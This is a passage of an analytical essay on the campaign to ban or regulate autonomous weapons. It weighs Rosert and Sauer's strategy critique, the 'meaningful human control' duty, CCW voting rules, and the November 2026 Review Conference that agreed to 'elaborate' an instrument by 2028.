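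The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was already changing when Rosert and Sauer wrote. Its *Campaigners Kit* (February 2020) describes a pre-emptive ban as a goal that "has not changed since its inception", but also expresses that goal positively, as keeping meaningful human control. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge the shift and urge campaigners to go much further.

### Does the "killer robots" label do any harm?

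Carpenter had also tested the label in her 2013 poll. Half of the respondents read about autonomous weapons in dry language and half read about killer robots. She found no significant difference in their answers, according to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), a release from her university. With about 500 people in each half, the survey could have missed a small effect, but not a large one.

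Carpenter and Kevin Young also studied the influence of science fiction, as they explain in Good Authority. They asked people which of a set of films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. Being reminded of science fiction first made no significant difference overall. Only people who had watched a great deal of it were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they were reminded first.

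These results refute the critics' charge that the campaign was scaremongering. They do not address Rosert and Sauer's worry that the label makes the danger seem distant. The surveys measured how many people object to the weapons, not how soon they expect them, and the people who have called the talks premature are diplomats. Bode and Huelss, who study how military practice shapes norms, share the worry and argue that a futuristic picture distracts from how automated features in existing weapons already affect security policy.

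A name other than "killer robots" might not have helped. Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, attributes most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers, not the campaign's own organisations. Newspapers would probably have mentioned the Terminator whatever the campaign called the weapons. Rosert's finding about the frightening image the word "napalm" evokes is another reason to hesitate before dropping the label. The two words differ, though, because people learned what napalm does from news reports about its victims, while they learned about killer robots from films.

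### Why campaigners reuse a strategy

Some months before Rosert and Sauer's article appeared, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) offered an explanation in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* for why such experienced people chose the old strategy, even if it fitted badly. It takes years to learn the UN's procedures, the law of weapons and how to document civilian harm. When one campaign ends, organisations and their staff look for a new issue on which they can use the same skills and work with the same colleagues.

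Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen traced this through interviews, career histories and the links between organisations' websites. Of the eight groups on the campaign's first steering committee, seven had worked closely on landmines or had leaders who had. Jody Williams, who had organised the landmine campaign, coined the term "killer robots". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the new campaign, told the researchers, "We don't do arms control," and explained that her organisation did humanitarian disarmament.

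This makes Rosert and Sauer's advice harder to follow than it looks. They treat the borrowed framing as a mistake campaigners could correct once someone pointed it out. If Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right, correcting it means asking professionals to put aside what they do best. The roboticists and philosophers of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control first wanted regulation, which involves technical argument about degrees of autonomy. Human Rights Watch and a small group called Article 36 moved early and made a ban the goal instead.

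Sources disagree about who founded the coalition and when. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that seven organisations founded it in November 2012 and only later invited the roboticist Noel Sharkey to join. The campaign's kit lists Sharkey's committee among the founders and dates the founding to October, and the author's note in Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* also calls the committee a co-founder. If the committee was a co-founder, the technical experts were less of an afterthought than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's account suggests.

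Rosert and Sauer's evidence also casts some doubt on their favourable assessment of the campaign's mobilisation. Several groups on the steering committee were putting few resources into the campaign. In June 2017 the disarmament website of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, one of the campaign's best-connected members, mentioned killer robots 28 times and "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times. The comparison is a little unfair because states were negotiating the nuclear ban that month. But Wareham also complained of shrinking funds, and a long list of members doesn't show how much each of them does.

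Copying earlier campaigns has also worked better than Rosert and Sauer's diagnosis might lead one to expect. From 2010, campaigners applied the humanitarian framing used against cluster munitions to nuclear weapons, and in 2017 they secured a treaty, although the nuclear-armed states did not join. This is consistent with the lesson that a strategy must suit the weapon, because nuclear weapons are a recognisable class and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki could testify.

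The complaint about indiscriminate weapons fits small arms poorly, because a rifle can be aimed. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International used humanitarian arguments anyway, the wider campaign collected stories of people who had suffered gun violence, and the Arms Trade Treaty followed in 2013. The treaty regulates sales but does not ban guns. A framing that fits badly may therefore be a bigger obstacle to banning a weapon than to regulating it.

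### What can two successes prove?

Both comparison cases ended in a ban. Because the study includes no campaign that had a good strategy and still failed, it cannot show that strategy led to the bans. A campaign against depleted uranium ammunition, for example, might have had an equally simple message and failed. Rosert's earlier comparison of napalm and cluster munitions was better designed in this respect because the outcomes differed.

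Rosert and Sauer concede that they cannot rank the components of a strategy or say which combination is enough, but they maintain that the comparison confirms the components are necessary. Their own account of lasers counts against this, because the ICRC got its ban without mobilising the public or shaming anyone, in a forum they describe as "not particularly favorable".

A rival explanation is that states give up weapons they can do without. The laser protocol left armies free to use lasers for everything except deliberate blinding, and the landmine convention went ahead without several of the powers that valued mines most. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect much greater benefits from them. Rosert and Sauer list saving personnel, operating without a radio link, and removing the delay between a human command and the machine's response. Governments that expect these benefits may refuse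 a ban however well campaigners present the case. They might listen more to arguments about their own security, such as the risk that two automated forces escalate a crisis before anyone can stop them. Rosert and Sauer mention such arguments but do not base their advice on them.

Recent events have made this explanation more plausible. Under the landmine convention, 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026). But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the convention in 2025 and 2026, all citing national security, and Ukraine suspended it in July 2025. Campaigners had persuaded these governments that mines were not worth having, but the stigma did not last when they faced a serious threat from Russia.

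### What campaigners say now

For that guide, published in May 2026, the clinic interviewed fourteen campaigners, three of them from Stop Killer Robots. The campaigners only partly agree with Rosert and Sauer about strategy. They want campaigns to keep their humanitarian focus and to share more with each other, including staff, hashtags and lessons from different treaties. Rosert and Sauer had warned that lessons from one weapon may not suit the next, a risk the guide barely mentions.

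On the other hand, the guide recommends tailoring the message to each state and explaining how a ban can serve national security, for instance by keeping a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. It also explains slow progress differently, attributing it to hostile governments, above all Russia's use of the consensus rule, and to lost funding. Nearly all the interviewees are insiders and the guide is meant to encourage them, so it is better evidence of what campaigners believe than of what works.

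### Does the diagnosis survive the weapons' arrival?

Rosert and Sauer did not accept that autonomous weapons were entirely in the future, because the Harpy was already in service. But campaigners lacked a record of harm. The Harvard clinic now reports civilian casualties from armed drones in the Middle East, Sudan and Ukraine, and from weapons that Israel used in Gaza with AI systems that support targeting decisions.

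None of this shows that a machine chose and attacked people by itself. A pilot may be steering the drone, and a decision-support system leaves the order to an officer, at least formally. The clinic itself treats these technologies as a warning and calls autonomous weapons an "impending threat".

Even so, it is harder to dismiss autonomous weapons as science fiction now than it was in 2020. Lasers likewise seemed more urgent once related devices had reached the battlefield. In 2017 Laura Boillot of Article 36 told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that earlier campaigns had relied on victims' testimony, and that "we can't do that with killer robots because these weapons haven't been used". Campaigners can now at least find people injured in AI-assisted attacks.

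Investigators cannot tell from an injury whether an autonomous weapon caused it. A missing leg in a minefield points to a mine, but a wound from a drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. To prove which one did, investigators would need the weapon's software records or an admission from the army that used it. And as more drones, missiles and guns acquire autonomous functions, it becomes harder to treat them as one class of weapon that states could ban as they banned the landmine.

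## What rule did they propose, where should it be adopted, and what has happened since?

Rosert and Sauer proposed a legal duty for armed forces to keep meaningful human control over their weapons, because no list of forbidden weapons could capture autonomy. Meaningful human control means that people rather than machines make the important decisions in selecting and attacking targets.

Article 36, one of the groups that had pushed for a ban, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". In *How to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert (2017) joined the calls for a ban on killer robots and also proposed making human control a new principle of humanitarian law. By 2020, in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer recommended a duty to maintain human control instead of a ban. They thought the debate was already moving in this direction. Diplomats in the CCW had begun to shift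 from defining the weapons to discussing the "human element" in their use, and the campaign had included a similar duty in a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty.

### How a duty differs from a ban

Suppose an army buys drones that need an operator's approval to attack, and two years later a software update lets them choose targets themselves. If autonomous weapons were banned, lawyers would have to decide whether the update made the drones prohibited weapons, and whether it matters that the army keeps the new function switched off. If the law instead required human control, they would ask who decided on a given attack and what that person knew about the target. They could ask the same questions about a missile, a gun turret or a future weapon.

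Under the duty, diplomats would also not need to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, which they had struggled to do for years, and armies could keep equipment that navigates or searches by itself. The duty would still amount to a ban on any weapon that left no room for human control in any use, because no army could use it lawfully.

Much then depends on how a treaty defines "meaningful". A naval officer defending a ship could check and approve every target, watch the system fire with a few seconds to stop it, or choose a stretch of sea, a time limit and a type of target and leave the rest to the machine. If a treaty required approval of every target, armies could no longer run Patriot batteries in automatic mode. If choosing the area and the type of target were enough, the treaty would permit even the Harpy.

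Negotiators would still have to agree on a threshold, but for human control instead of autonomy. That is probably easier, because officers already decide how long a weapon may operate and over what area. But Rosert and Sauer admit that the concept of human control is "still quite fuzzy", and they observe that most governments support it only in words. The vagueness may explain the weak support, because a government can safely endorse human control as long as nobody has told it which of its weapons have too little of it.

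A duty is also harder to verify than a ban on objects. Members of the landmine convention can count the mines they destroy, but inspectors checking a duty of human control would have to examine training, orders and the software's records of particular attacks, mostly after the event. The principle of distinction already works in humanitarian law without inspectors, but violations of it tend to leave dead civilians as evidence, whereas an attack without human control may look like any other. The duty could therefore work as law and still be weak as arms control, since no government could be sure that its rivals were observing it.

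### What the Red Cross and the campaign ask for now

Both the ICRC and the campaign have sought more than a duty. In an advocacy paper of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) explains that it wants to prevent the use of only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. In a working paper from the same month on what a treaty should contain, the ICRC (2026) asks states to prohibit systems that target people. It would allow other systems to target only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank, and not a bridge or a house that becomes a target because of how the enemy uses it.

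This draws the line between people and things, where the dignity argument is clearest, and would probably leave the Harpy legal within limits. It also gives human control a different role than Rosert does, since she makes human control the requirement. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC argued that human control should guide how states draft and interpret a treaty, even if the text never explicitly requires it.

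The ICRC's version is more definite, because a commander doesn't have to settle what "meaningful" means to know that a system may not target people. But it brings back some of the classification problems that Rosert and Sauer wanted to avoid, such as whether a munition that attacks trucks is targeting the drivers.

Human Rights Watch (2022) proposes prohibiting some autonomous weapons and requiring meaningful human control over all others. The campaign is therefore now closer to Rosert's 2017 proposal, which combined a ban with a duty, than to the advice she and Sauer gave three years later. Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, gave the broadest recent statement of the principle in *ICRC president* (2026), an address to the UN Security Council on 24 November. She said that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

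### Why stay in the CCW?

In 2019, Rosert and Sauer expected that the CCW would only do preparatory work for a treaty made elsewhere, but a year later they advised campaigners not to leave the CCW yet.

Their main reason was a rule of thumb from research on norms. Once about a third of all states, including influential ones, support a norm, others begin to adopt it because so many already have. Scholars call this a norm cascade. In 2020 only 30 states backed a ban on autonomous weapons. Most were in the Global South, and Austria was the only member of the European Union. No state had taken the lead, either. Canada and Norway, which had led on landmines and cluster munitions, were relatively quiet this time.

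Cluster munitions are an awkward precedent for the one-third test, because the last group of states to leave the CCW successfully had less than half that level of support. At a CCW review conference in 2006, only 25 states, about 13 per cent of the UN's membership, supported a declaration on these weapons that Sweden presented. Supporters feared that too few governments would accept Norway's invitation to negotiate in Oslo, but the process succeeded. Support from a third of all states therefore cannot be a condition for leaving. Rosert and Sauer point out that the 25 included several European middle powers and that momentum was clearly growing. This plausibly explains the success, but it suggests that who the supporters are matters more than how many there are.

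Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that progress inside the CCW was unlikely because its members had no common purpose, decided by consensus and set no deadlines, and because the participation of outsiders was not guaranteed. It judged that the 2021 review conference and three expert meetings up to July 2022 had accomplished little.

### Could the CCW take a vote?

Rosert had already proposed, in the January 2021 policy brief *Majorities, Not Consensus*, that the CCW decide by two-thirds majority instead of consensus. The CCW had failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions, and she warned that a third failure would considerably damage its legitimacy. She wanted it to remain the main place where states resolve such questions, not only discuss them.

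A majority vote would deal with more than one of the obstacles Human Rights Watch lists, because a majority could also set deadlines and decide who may attend. It could not create a common purpose, which Canada ensured in the landmine talks through its voting rules.

Rosert and Sauer's legal argument is that consensus is a Geneva tradition that the convention does not necessarily require. Article 8 of the convention partly supports them. It lets a conference agree on additional protocols without prescribing consensus or any particular majority. But it also provides that states adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. An opponent of voting could therefore argue that new protocols also require consensus.

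Article 8 also provides for protocols on further "categories" of conventional weapons, which is a problem for a rule designed to avoid categories. The wording need not prevent the CCW's members from adopting the rule, since they have already adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which covers what many different weapons leave behind.

The practical obstacle is larger than the legal one. Each review conference must first settle its rules of procedure, and a state that wants to keep its veto can use it to block any change to them. To get past the veto, the majority would have to insist on deciding by vote whether to allow voting. Governments that value the CCW because Russia and the United States belong to it have good reason to avoid that confrontation.

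CCW members choose which protocols to accept, so a protocol on autonomous weapons adopted by majority vote would not bind the states that voted against it. The major military powers could stay outside it, as they did with the landmine convention, but they would lose the power to weaken its text. Unlike a separate treaty, majority voting would let supporters use an existing institution and keep their opponents in the negotiations, though those opponents might leave the CCW altogether.

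A protocol without the major powers might still influence them. Rosert and Sauer cite research that found the landmine convention induced even non-members to comply. That influence would be weaker for autonomous weapons because compliance is difficult to verify.

Rosert also predicted in the brief that if states did not launch negotiations in 2021, supporters would probably pursue a treaty outside the CCW. States launched none that year, and nearly six years later supporters were still asking the CCW for a mandate.

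### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters had more success in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Spoljaric jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. According to *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, 152 states then voted for a resolution on the subject. Stop Killer Robots has counted 163 supporters for another such resolution. A government that votes for these resolutions does not commit itself to a treaty and can still resist negotiations in Geneva.

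The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In August the ICRC (2026) had judged that the expert group's draft elements for a treaty were already a sufficient basis for negotiations. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, asked the conference for a strict mandate. Under this mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian, experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol the same year. The United States largely preferred to let states impose their own controls.

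A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day of the talks, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that a majority of the world's governments supported its position.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. He traces how the proposed mandate shrank as supporters tried to get Russia and the United States to agree to it.

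| When | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
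| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its head of delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations.

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he describes who objected to which word in closed meetings, but news agencies confirm the outcome. According to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that negotiators spent hours on a handful of words and that Russia's opposition weakened the result. It also reports that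 around 100 countries wanted binding rules, which fits the campaign's count. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) adds that the eventual rules could be optional.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired it, called the deal a significant achievement, and a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it "could have been much worse". Thoeni's view is reasonable compared with 2020, when the CCW's experts had a mandate only to discuss the subject and report. States have now agreed on what to produce and by when. But any one of the 128 members can still block the instrument or insist that it remain voluntary.

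### Are there enough states now?

A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64 states, and whether a treaty's supporters have passed that number depends on what they support.

| Supporters | Demand | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (2020) | A ban on autonomous weapons | 16 per cent |
| 50 (October 2026) | A strict, time-limited negotiating mandate | 26 per cent |
| More than 70 (2026) | The start of negotiations on a legal instrument | At least 36 per cent |
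| 98 (November 2026) | A legally binding instrument, by the campaign's count at the conference | 51 per cent |
| 130 (August 2026) | A legally binding instrument, by the campaign's count of all statements to date | 67 per cent |

The last figure is from Stop Killer Robots (2026). The rise from 30 to 98 since 2020 does not mean that support has tripled, because a government can want a binding instrument and still oppose a ban. Such an instrument could permit most autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Support for starting negotiations, the demand that matters most to a decision about leaving, is slightly above a third.

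Rosert and Sauer's other conditions seem closer to being met than in 2020. France, Germany and Italy signed Ireland's statement, so Austria is no longer alone in the European Union. Brazil and Mexico also signed, which gives supporters the coalition of Western and Global South states that Rosert and Sauer had found missing. Ireland has at least begun to act as a leader. If their advice was to wait for a critical mass and a leader, much of the reason for waiting no longer applies.

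Majority voting might have changed the outcome of the conference. Under Rosert's two-thirds rule, the early proposal would have needed votes from 86 of the CCW's 128 members. If at least 86 of the 98 states were members and had voted for it, it would have passed, and supporters would not have had to trade it away overnight. But some might have voted differently if supporting it meant openly breaking with the United States and Russia.

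Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the campaign's goals, blamed the consensus principle for an "empty agreement". Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready for a new process outside the present framework, and Løvold thinks supporters now have no other choice. None of the critics whom Reuters, the Associated Press and Løvold quote after the conference suggested changing how the CCW votes.

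That would require a government to issue an invitation, as Canada and Norway once did, and the European middle powers to accept it. The 50 states behind Ireland's statement asked for negotiations in Geneva, but they did not promise to attend talks that Russia and the United States would probably boycott.
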